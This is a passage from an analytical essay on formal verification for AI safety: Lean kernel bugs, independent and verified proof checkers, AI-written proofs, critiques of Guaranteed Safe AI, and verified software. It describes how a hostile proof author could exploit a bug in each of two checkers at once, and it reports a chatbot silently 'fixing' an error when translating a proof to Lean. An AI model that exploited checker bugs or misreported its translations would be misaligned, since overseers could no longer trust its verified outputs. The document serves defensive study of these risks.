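The simplest defence is to have Lean list the axioms a proof depends on. Most ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. The Trail of Bits proof depended on a fourth, which represented the assumption about compiled code, so anyone who looked at the list could see something was odd. The same check could not catch the Collatz disproof. Brossard (2026) points out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that Lean listed no suspicious axioms for it, because the fault let the proof through without any.

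A second defence is to export the proof to a plain file, which cannot run code, and give it to checkers that other people have written. The main one is *nanoda*, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional kernel faults that Selsam had found by then. People had deliberately searched for those faults, so they don't show how often a separate checker would help an ordinary user, but they do answer Paulson's objection.

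| Fault | Where it was | What stops a false proof that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (July) | Lean's kernel; also the checker lean4lean | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| Joined-up comparisons (August) | Lean's kernel | Nanoda |
| Statement mistaken for data (August) | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| Overflowing counter (August) | Software under Lean's kernel | Nanoda, which doesn't use that software |
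| Two versions of a text function (September) | Lean's compiled code | The list of axioms |

Two checkers can fail together for several reasons. Lean4lean had the July fault because its author had copied that part of the design from Lean's official kernel. Nanoda is a separate program in a different language, yet it accepted the same false proof as Lean in one of the August cases. The Collatz disproof got past both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda by using a different bug in each. Lean's kernel ignored a parameter. Nanoda checked that parameter, but the old copy wrongly accepted the expression that the disproof put there.

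This last case matters most where the author of a proof may be hostile. If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, about one false proof in a million would get past both. But an attacker who knows one bug in each can write a single false proof that both accept. Lean's guidance on validating proofs therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group.

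*Comparator*, another of Lean's tools, guards against submissions that prove something other than what was asked. A trusted file states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof, and comparator checks that the submission fills the gap without altering the statement. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* gives an example in which the file requires a number and a proof that it is greater than 37. A submission that supplies 38 with a proof passes, while one that proved only that 38 is greater than 7 would fail. Comparator still depends on a sound kernel, and Lean's note of 28 July 2026 warns that the Collatz bug worked even against people who used the tool.

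The most ambitious defence is a checker that itself comes with a proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that since October Lean has included one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like those of July and August, and it also deals with the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed.

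This assurance is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The circularity would hide a problem only if con-leche had a flaw and its correctness proof exploited a fault in the official kernel. A bug in Lean's compiler could also make con-leche malfunction, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same method. Compiler bugs would now go unnoticed only if they affected the Lean and Rust versions in the same way.

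### Four questions for an AI-written proof

On 12 November 2026, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask before believing a proof of this kind. Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. Two records of how people checked it are Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and the log that Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept on the first day. Between them they answer all four questions:

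1. *Does the Lean statement match the theorem people have in mind?* The statement is a short definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* Two independent tools compared it with a trusted copy of the statement and found an exact match. The proof uses only the three standard axioms.
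4. *Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?* The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and several other checkers all accepted it.

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, and the checking was quick. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean at the time returned no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version of con-leche could.

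A very large proof can be hard for outsiders to compile. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's last theorem, made at the company's request. The writer's computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic had given him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Whether it is the right theorem

Only the first question needs human judgement, and a kernel cannot help answer it. The Xena post illustrates this with a plausible version of Fermat's last theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. This statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

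This particular mistake would soon come to light, since nobody could prove the statement unless the kernel had a bug. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the statement can then be proved. If the author had accidentally limited the theorem to cases where *c* is smaller than *a*, it would be true and almost trivial, since *aⁿ* alone would exceed *cⁿ*. A reader who saw only "Fermat's last theorem, checked in Lean" would notice nothing wrong.

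Experts can easily read a short statement, but many theorems depend on long chains of definitions. The Xena post mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. It also discusses a proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, and when the post was written, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is good evidence that no definition leaves out one of the groups, because that would make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence that no definition is too loose, because a loose definition would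 only make the theorem easier to prove. A specification for complicated software could well need as many definitions, and whether it captures safety would be a separate question.

Sometimes the Lean code is about a different result from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. According to the Xena post, of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but readers may wrongly assume that if a paper comes with Lean code, a computer has checked its main result.

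In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raised a related problem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which is that even when the Lean statement is right, the Lean proof may not be a translation of the written one. They gave a chatbot a correct theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it corrected the error without saying so and produced a valid proof. That proof established the theorem, even though the written argument was still wrong.

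Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives by using four further derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code uses five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes its main theorem. But they argue that someone who wants to rely on the paper's own lemmas still needs other mathematicians to review them.

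They also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. This result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often a good AI system mistranslates a particular one. The mismatch often matters little for assurance, because an engineer who needs to know that a program meets its specification can rely on any valid proof of that theorem. It matters a good deal if an AI system translates the requirement itself, because the formal statement may not mean what the requirement's writers intended.

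### How the record compares with tests and human review

Nobody can yet estimate the failure rate of proof checkers. People found the false proofs of 2026 by looking for faults, usually with AI. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that very few serious bugs had turned up in the many years before, and writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. De Moura expects more bugs of this kind to turn up because AI is so good at finding them.

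The record for honest proofs looks very good. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, most of which people wrote before anyone had verified a checker. Con-leche can now recheck the whole library in about 100 seconds, and de Moura reports no theorem that failed. Rechecking is also easier than in human review, because developers who fix a kernel can run every old proof through it again, whereas nobody can ask all the referees of the past twenty years to reread their papers for a newly discovered kind of mistake. Brossard is right that a kernel fault undermines any safety certificate that relied on the faulty version, but only until somebody reruns the proofs through the fixed kernel.

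Human review of written proofs is much less reliable. Manuel Eberl, replying to Paulson on the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that formalizing almost any non-trivial paper proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases. He called this at most a slight exaggeration. Many of those gaps are easy to repair, so they don't mean most published theorems are false.

OpenAI's 722 papers provide only weak evidence that papers with Lean code contain fewer errors. The company withdrew three of the 722 because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three errors distributed at random would all fall among those papers about one time in six. If a single mistake spread to all three, the evidence is even weaker.

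Lean's kernel is a fairly small program that checks thousands of proofs every day, yet its faults remained until AI systems deliberately searched for them. Testing can miss such faults because ordinary use rarely produces the strange definitions that an attacker would write. One run of the official kernel is therefore not enough to check a proof from an untrusted AI. But an up-to-date set of independent checkers, at least one of them verified, is much harder to fool than any set of tests that the AI could study in advance.

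Errors in what people choose to prove are far more common than errors in checking. Long before AI wrote proofs, Paulson said on the Isabelle mailing list that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a bug of this kind in a proof assistant, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

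## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it cannot check those assumptions against the computers, people or viruses they describe. It therefore cannot detect unrealistic models, which Paulson has seen spoil so much work. Andrew Dickson raised this objection in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, counts the essay as one of the two most substantive critiques.

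### Dickson's objections

Dickson mainly argues against the strongest version of the case for proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Dickson replies that no engineered system comes with such a proof, even though a drone that provably could not crash would be worth a great deal of money.

Dickson gives the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of what verification does achieve. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail from its own bugs. They proved nothing about the descent, or even about a short circuit in the lander's computer. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

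He expects the gap to be wider still for the AI risks that people fear most. Biologists have no complete set of rules for working out what a new virus will do. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can take years to run its course. Society is no easier to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone, a modeller would have to know who will read it and where they will repeat it. People also disagree about what misinformation is, since even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

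Even complete rules would not be enough, because a prediction also needs an accurate starting point. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes, and a model of how a virus affects a person would have to include much of the rest of the body too.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. A DNA synthesiser might come with a valid proof that it cannot make dangerous sequences, but the buyer would still need to check that its circuits match those in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that relying on such proofs would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

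He expected AI to become good at finding proofs, and it has. He doubted that AI would soon supply the missing models and measurements, which is a separate skill.

### Proving something smaller

Omohundro's main reply to Dickson, in the discussion below the essay, is that engineers can design a system so that its safety is provable, and need not work with whatever system they happen to have. In his example, a DNA synthesiser would refuse any sequence that lacked a digital signature from an authority that had judged it safe, and would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The theorem would then be about this locking mechanism, which engineers can describe exactly, and the machine would not have to predict what each sequence would do inside a body.

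This theorem can be proved without simulating a body, but it is also weaker. It guarantees that the machine makes only what the authority has approved, and the authority may approve something dangerous by mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both kinds of guarantee. Their easy early targets include a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In a more ambitious example, an AI system verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection is strong against the ambitious version but mostly doesn't apply to the modest one.

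Omohundro also denies that a proof requires a simulation. Take a weight of mass *m* that swings on a spring of stiffness *k*. If nothing disturbs it, its energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² stays constant, where *v* is its speed and *x* its distance from the resting point. Since ½*mv*² is never negative, ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, and so

|*x*| ≤ √(2*E*/*k*).

With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 20 centimetres from its resting point. The proof needs an upper limit on the energy but not the exact starting position, so it also partly answers the objection about initial conditions. But the proof stops applying as soon as someone pushes the weight, and nobody knows of a comparable quantity for a human brain or an economy.

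The choice of what to protect matters even more. A proof can address whether attackers can break into a program, because that depends on the program and its inputs, and the proof can cover every input. Proving that the program cannot damage anything else would also mean accounting for everything it might affect. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on another continent, and nobody can describe that bug in a specification before someone has found it.

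Omohundro writes that he is mainly concerned with protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, the more tractable of these two problems. But Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted proofs that an AGI never lies and never invents a biological weapon. Those proofs would have to describe a large part of the world outside the system.

Omohundro's other example is bridges, which people trust because engineers follow well-tested design rules. An AI could prove that its bridge design follows the same rules, and anyone could check the proof. But those rules were tested by engineers who wanted their bridges to stand. An AI that wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, which is why he wants the models the rules are based on to become more precise.

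### People who may do anything within limits

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest using *nondeterminism* instead. The world model includes every action a person might take, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them.

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. The specification is that it never touches anyone while it is moving. The world model lets people walk in any direction, and turn whenever they like, at up to 2 metres per second. In half a second a person covers at most 1 metre and the robot at most half a metre, so if the robot starts to brake whenever somebody comes within 1.6 metres, it will always stop before they meet. This guarantee doesn't depend on predicting where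 people will walk. But it fails if someone runs at 6 metres per second, because a runner covers 3 metres while the robot brakes.

The modeller could allow for runners by making the robot brake earlier, though it would then stop more often. Allowing for everything that people might do would restrict a chatbot much more. Someone could use almost any true fact about chemistry to hurt another person. If the world model includes that person, hardly any useful answer satisfies the specification "nobody comes to harm", and if it leaves them out, the guarantee does not cover the case that matters. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology for an AI that might learn to exploit it. Nondeterminism works well where physical limits restrict what people can do, but it helps little where the danger is that a system will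 persuade them.

### How good the models and specifications are

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, like verifiers, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked as intended.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of cause-and-effect models, which people can test against known scientific models |
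| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A chatbot is at level 0 if its developers release it after testing it on typical questions, without stating any assumptions about its future users. The compression library that Ammann describes comes close to level 5, because the theorem that decompressing a file restores the original involves nothing outside the computer. One system can combine several levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it.

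Level 4 answers Dickson's complaint about missing rules most directly. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is completely accurate under some conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They admit that this would take an immense amount of computation. They also concede in a footnote that perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data.

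Specifications have a scale of their own:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
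| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every situation |

At level 1, near the bottom of the scale, a panel of volunteers might rate a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. At level 7, a household robot's specification would have to determine in advance whether the robot should bring another glass of wine to someone whose doctor has told them to stop drinking.

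The ranking does not account for how likely people are to succeed at each level. "Nobody can log in without the right password" is only level 3, but engineers can state it exactly, and it may protect people better than a failed attempt at level 6.

### Defining harm

An appendix to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues shows what a formal definition of harm might look like. Each outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and each situation gets a default value for what one would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and another action would have led to a better one.

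Suppose a chatbot tells a user with chest pain to lie down, and the user survives with a damaged heart, an outcome worth 0.4. Advice to call an ambulance would have led to an outcome worth 0.9. If the default is the result of ordinary medical care, worth perhaps 0.8, the chatbot caused harm. If the default is what would have happened without the chatbot, and the user would have lain down anyway, the default is also worth 0.4. The outcome is then no worse than the default, so by the definition, the chatbot caused no harm. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and somebody has to choose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

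Developers could instead measure something simpler that usually goes along with harm, such as the number of complaints. But a capable system could find ways to improve the measure without reducing the harm, for example by making it hard to complain, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from examples of human choices does not remove the problem, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, would fit several different accounts of what people want.

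Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. This is fair where developers train a system to maximise a score. But a tester can recognise a harmful answer without a definition of harm, so the difficulty of writing a formal statement is a bigger problem for proof than for testing.

### When the model may be wrong

Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misdescribed the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, which can aim for a nonzero upper limit on the probability of failure. Dickson replied that the limit would have to be very close to zero to be of interest, because a single dangerous virus could be a catastrophe. Both points are reasonable, and they make it important to know how much an imperfect model weakens a guarantee.

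Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose that someone has proved that a system will meet its specification for *n* steps in the world model. At each step, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, even given that it has been right so far. The probability that it is right at every step is then at least

(1 − ε) × (1 − ε) × … × (1 − ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ,

and in that case the specification holds in the real world too. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and *n* = 10⁶, this gives about 37%. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of error per step therefore supports only a weak guarantee over a million steps. For a system that acts once a second, a million steps take less than 12 days.

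| Time in use, at one step per second | Guarantee if ε = 10⁻⁶ | Guarantee if ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 99.6% | 99.9996% |
| One day | 91.7% | 99.99% |
| A million seconds | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| One year | Practically zero | 96.9% |

These figures are lower limits. Many errors in a model are harmless, so a system with a guarantee of 37% may be much safer than that.

One remedy is to approve the system for a short time and verify it again before it continues. That helps only if the new check can catch an error in the model. Daily approvals for a year give the same guarantee as a single year-long approval if they all rely on the same uncorrected model.

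The formula also needs a value for ε, which nobody can prove from inside the model. It suits occasional errors, such as a gust of wind stronger than the model allows, but is of little use if the model was wrong from the start. If the modellers overlooked a way to fool the robot's camera, an attacker who finds it can use it at the first step and at every later one. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* (If Anyone Builds It) gives much the same reason, that people may be wrong about how the world works, for rejecting the demand for a proof that a superintelligent AI will be good.

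Dalrymple and colleagues want to monitor the system in use for signs that its world model is inaccurate. If the monitor finds any, a trustworthy backup would take over, since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This criticism works only against an unconditional guarantee. If a proof about a robot assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, it makes sense for the robot to watch for people who do.

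Their more general defence is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. This is true, but different methods rely on different assumptions. A test drive takes place among real pedestrians, so the testers don't need a model of them. They only need to assume that traffic will stay much the same.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, which suggests that good enough models are possible. This gives some hope about prediction, but a proof of safety has to cover every plan, using a model that people have reason to trust, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way.

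### What happened to verified systems

Computers are relatively easy to model because people designed them and wrote down how they should behave. Even so, engineers who verified software have made wrong assumptions about the machines and programs around it.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Most of it comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the code. In 2011 a University of Utah team reported on Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs and compares the results from different compilers. The team found bugs in all 11 compilers it tested and reported 325 bugs in total.

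Six of the bugs found in the CompCert compiler made it translate programs wrongly without any warning, and all six were in a part that the proof did not cover. In one case, a program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled version got the result false. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor also left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the compiler could produce an invalid instruction, although the next tool in the chain rejected it.

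CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the compiler. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no wrong translations, despite about six years of processor time. In the verified part, the team found none of the errors it had found at the same stage of every other compiler.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern. They examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers, so that the service survives if one server crashes. The rules by which the servers stay in agreement, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly. All three prototypes came with machine-checked proofs, and the researchers found 16 bugs:

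| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required a server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
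| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to stay available. Several arose because the programmers had overlooked ordinary facts about networks. One server relied on each request arriving in one piece, and another relied on the network never delivering the same message twice.

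Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch off the server's protection against duplicate requests, and the altered server still passed verification. The proof was valid, but a user could easily have expected it to cover duplicates. A bank that relied on the proof alone might have made the same payment twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

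Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers did not look for faults in the operating systems or hardware. But they found no protocol bugs, which is impressive because mature systems without proofs have many. The prototype with the least unverified code had no bugs in the code connecting its verified part to the rest of the system. The faults were concentrated in a few hundred lines, which makes testing for them practical. The researchers' tests of those lines detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

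### Faults below the software

Software proofs usually assume that memory keeps whatever a program stores in it. An attack called *Rowhammer* breaks this assumption by reading certain memory cells repeatedly until the electrical disturbance changes the contents of neighbouring cells. Attackers can use it to extract secret keys, even if the software contains no mistakes. Omohundro says that the problem has worsened as manufacturers have packed memory cells more closely together, and that attackers have kept finding ways around the fixes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of hardware.

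Their remedy, taken from Tegmark and Omohundro, is to extend proofs down to the physics of each chip and sensor, and to build devices that provably reveal tampering. For memory chips already in use, Omohundro proposes modelling the electrical effect and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous patterns. Both ideas depend on an accurate physical model. Neither answers Dickson's question of whether the actual chip matches the one in the proof, which manufacturers would have to settle by inspection and testing.

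### A proof that reaches the processor

Theorems can now cover some of the assumptions that caused trouble in 2011 and 2017. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. They proved that its kernel never breaks its internal rules, whatever order eight processor cores work in. The theorem covers the finished machine instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also allows for power failure at any instant, including the kind of moment when the server in the earlier study lost its data.

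The proof uses a detailed description of RISC-V, a widely used processor design. The organisation responsible for the RISC-V standard has adopted this description. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of memory, disk and other devices. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor description, so even an official model of a machine can be wrong.

The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof code for 6,657 lines of operating system. AI agents helped write the proofs and intermediate specifications, but the researchers planned the work in detail and started from an existing processor model. This is evidence that AI makes it practical to prove things about much more detailed models, but it is weaker evidence against Dickson's doubt that AI will supply models where none exist.

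Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved that if a user types "echo hello world", xv6 will print nothing except "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this theorem, so they suggest running xv6 to confirm that it responds. They have not proved that one program cannot obtain another's secrets.

The remaining assumptions are mostly about hardware. In the model, stored data changes only when a processor core or a device writes to memory, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks like Rowhammer. The model also keeps each core's writes in order, but the RISC-V standard allows some chips to reorder them. An engineer would have to check both assumptions for the particular chip before relying on the proof.

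## What can now be proved about software and neural networks

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, went beyond teaching systems like xv6 and reported proofs, co-authored by Zeldovich, about software that people already rely on. All of this work concerns ordinary code, in which every instruction has a fixed and documented effect. Researchers can also prove things about trained neural networks, but only for much smaller systems and much narrower properties, so success with code is little evidence of what can be proved about networks.

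### Turning tests into theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually tests open-source libraries by fuzzing them. Each library comes with small test programs, or entry points, which take any string of bytes and hand it to the library, for example as if it were a document to open. If the library crashes, the test has found a bug. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests, from 123 libraries, into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. In outline, it had three steps:

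1. Compile the test program and the library into a single program for a RISC-V processor.
2. State the theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
3. Have Claude write a proof, and have Rocq's kernel check it.

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not access, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a check that programmers write into the code, such as "this length is never negative".

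There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs under 64 MB. A proof can cover them all because it works through the program's loops instead of checking each input. Suppose a program copies its input, one byte at a time, into a space with 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, and stops when the input ends or its position counter reaches 100. To prove that every write goes to a valid position, we show that the counter is between 0 and 100 at the start of every turn of the loop. This is true on the first turn, when the counter is 0. If it is true on one turn, it is also true on the next, because the program writes only when the counter is below 100 and then raises it by one, to 100 at most. Every write therefore goes to a valid position, however long the input is.

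If the programmer had let the loop run once more at 100, the proof would fail at the writing step. A tester would need an input of more than 100 bytes to trigger the bug, and might miss it even then, because writing one byte too far doesn't always cause a crash.

Several libraries had bugs that Claude had to patch before it could prove anything. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One, much like the faulty loop above, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had escaped detection for years. OSS-Fuzz had been testing the same libraries through the same entry points, so this is good evidence that proof finds faults that extensive random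 testing misses.

### The effort compared with seL4

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the verification of seL4 at 20 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Ammann's letter gives 27 person-years, and either figure explains why so few people verified software in the past. Anthropic's page lists 15 authors. If all of them had worked full-time for four weeks, they would have spent a little over one person-year on 123 libraries. This excludes the cost of computing and the years other people had already spent building Rocq and describing RISC-V processors, but expert labour per proof has plainly fallen a great deal.

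Proofs have become longer. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its headline, and according to OpenNET, a program of 18,000 instructions needed a proof of about 600,000 lines. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction, compared with 23 per line of C for seL4. A line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude's proofs are probably several times as long for the same amount of source code.

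These longer proofs also establish less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does what its specification describes. By contrast, a program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy all 239 theorems. So proving that software does not crash certainly takes less work than it did, but the comparison is weaker evidence that the same is true of proving that software does its job.

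There are some signs that verifying software is also taking less work. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard for its data format. Slides from Lean (2026) quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptography library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This is a remark rather than a measurement, and cryptography suits proof unusually well because mathematicians have already defined what each function should compute. The same slides describe how Ilya Sergey, at the National University of Singapore, verified a safety checker for the programming language Move, with 39,000 lines of supporting theory. Claude handled the repairs and routine cases, but people still had to come up with new proof strategies.

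### What the software proofs leave out

Each theorem covers one entry point, and a library may have functions that no test program calls. Each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Where Claude had to patch a library, the guarantee applies only to the patched version. Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, so the 239 theorems are the successes among a larger number of attempts. It has invited outsiders to check the proofs.

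Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V. A compiler produces a different program for x86, which the theorem does not cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards closing this gap, a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86. The two security firms involved believe it is the first of its kind to be published. They used frontier models guided by human experts, and Leip notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V. Like Anthropic, they worked on the compiled program, which keeps the compiler out of the trusted base.

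A more basic gap is that software can be wrong without crashing, as when a login page accepts any password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers logic bugs like this, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. But finding some logic bugs does not prove that none remain. To prove that, someone first has to state the implicit rule explicitly.

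A standards document already contained the rule for zlib, but most software has no such document. Google's *zerocopy* team faces a typical case. Programmers using the language Rust can switch off some of its safety checks in passages marked "unsafe", and they explain in English comments why each passage is safe anyway. According to the Lean slides, these passages account for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. The team is building a tool that lets programmers or AI agents write the same reasons as formal specifications that Lean can check.

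Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the shift Ammann expected, from finding proofs to getting specifications and assumptions right, has already happened. They discuss a case at Anthropic in which Boris Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's own software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call the result good news, but note that a run in which the AI chooses both the specification and the proof does not settle whether the code is correct. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in saying that experts are still necessary. But their argument is sound, and it fits the rest of the record, in which the proofs that came quickly had a ready-made specification.

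### How a verifier bounds a network

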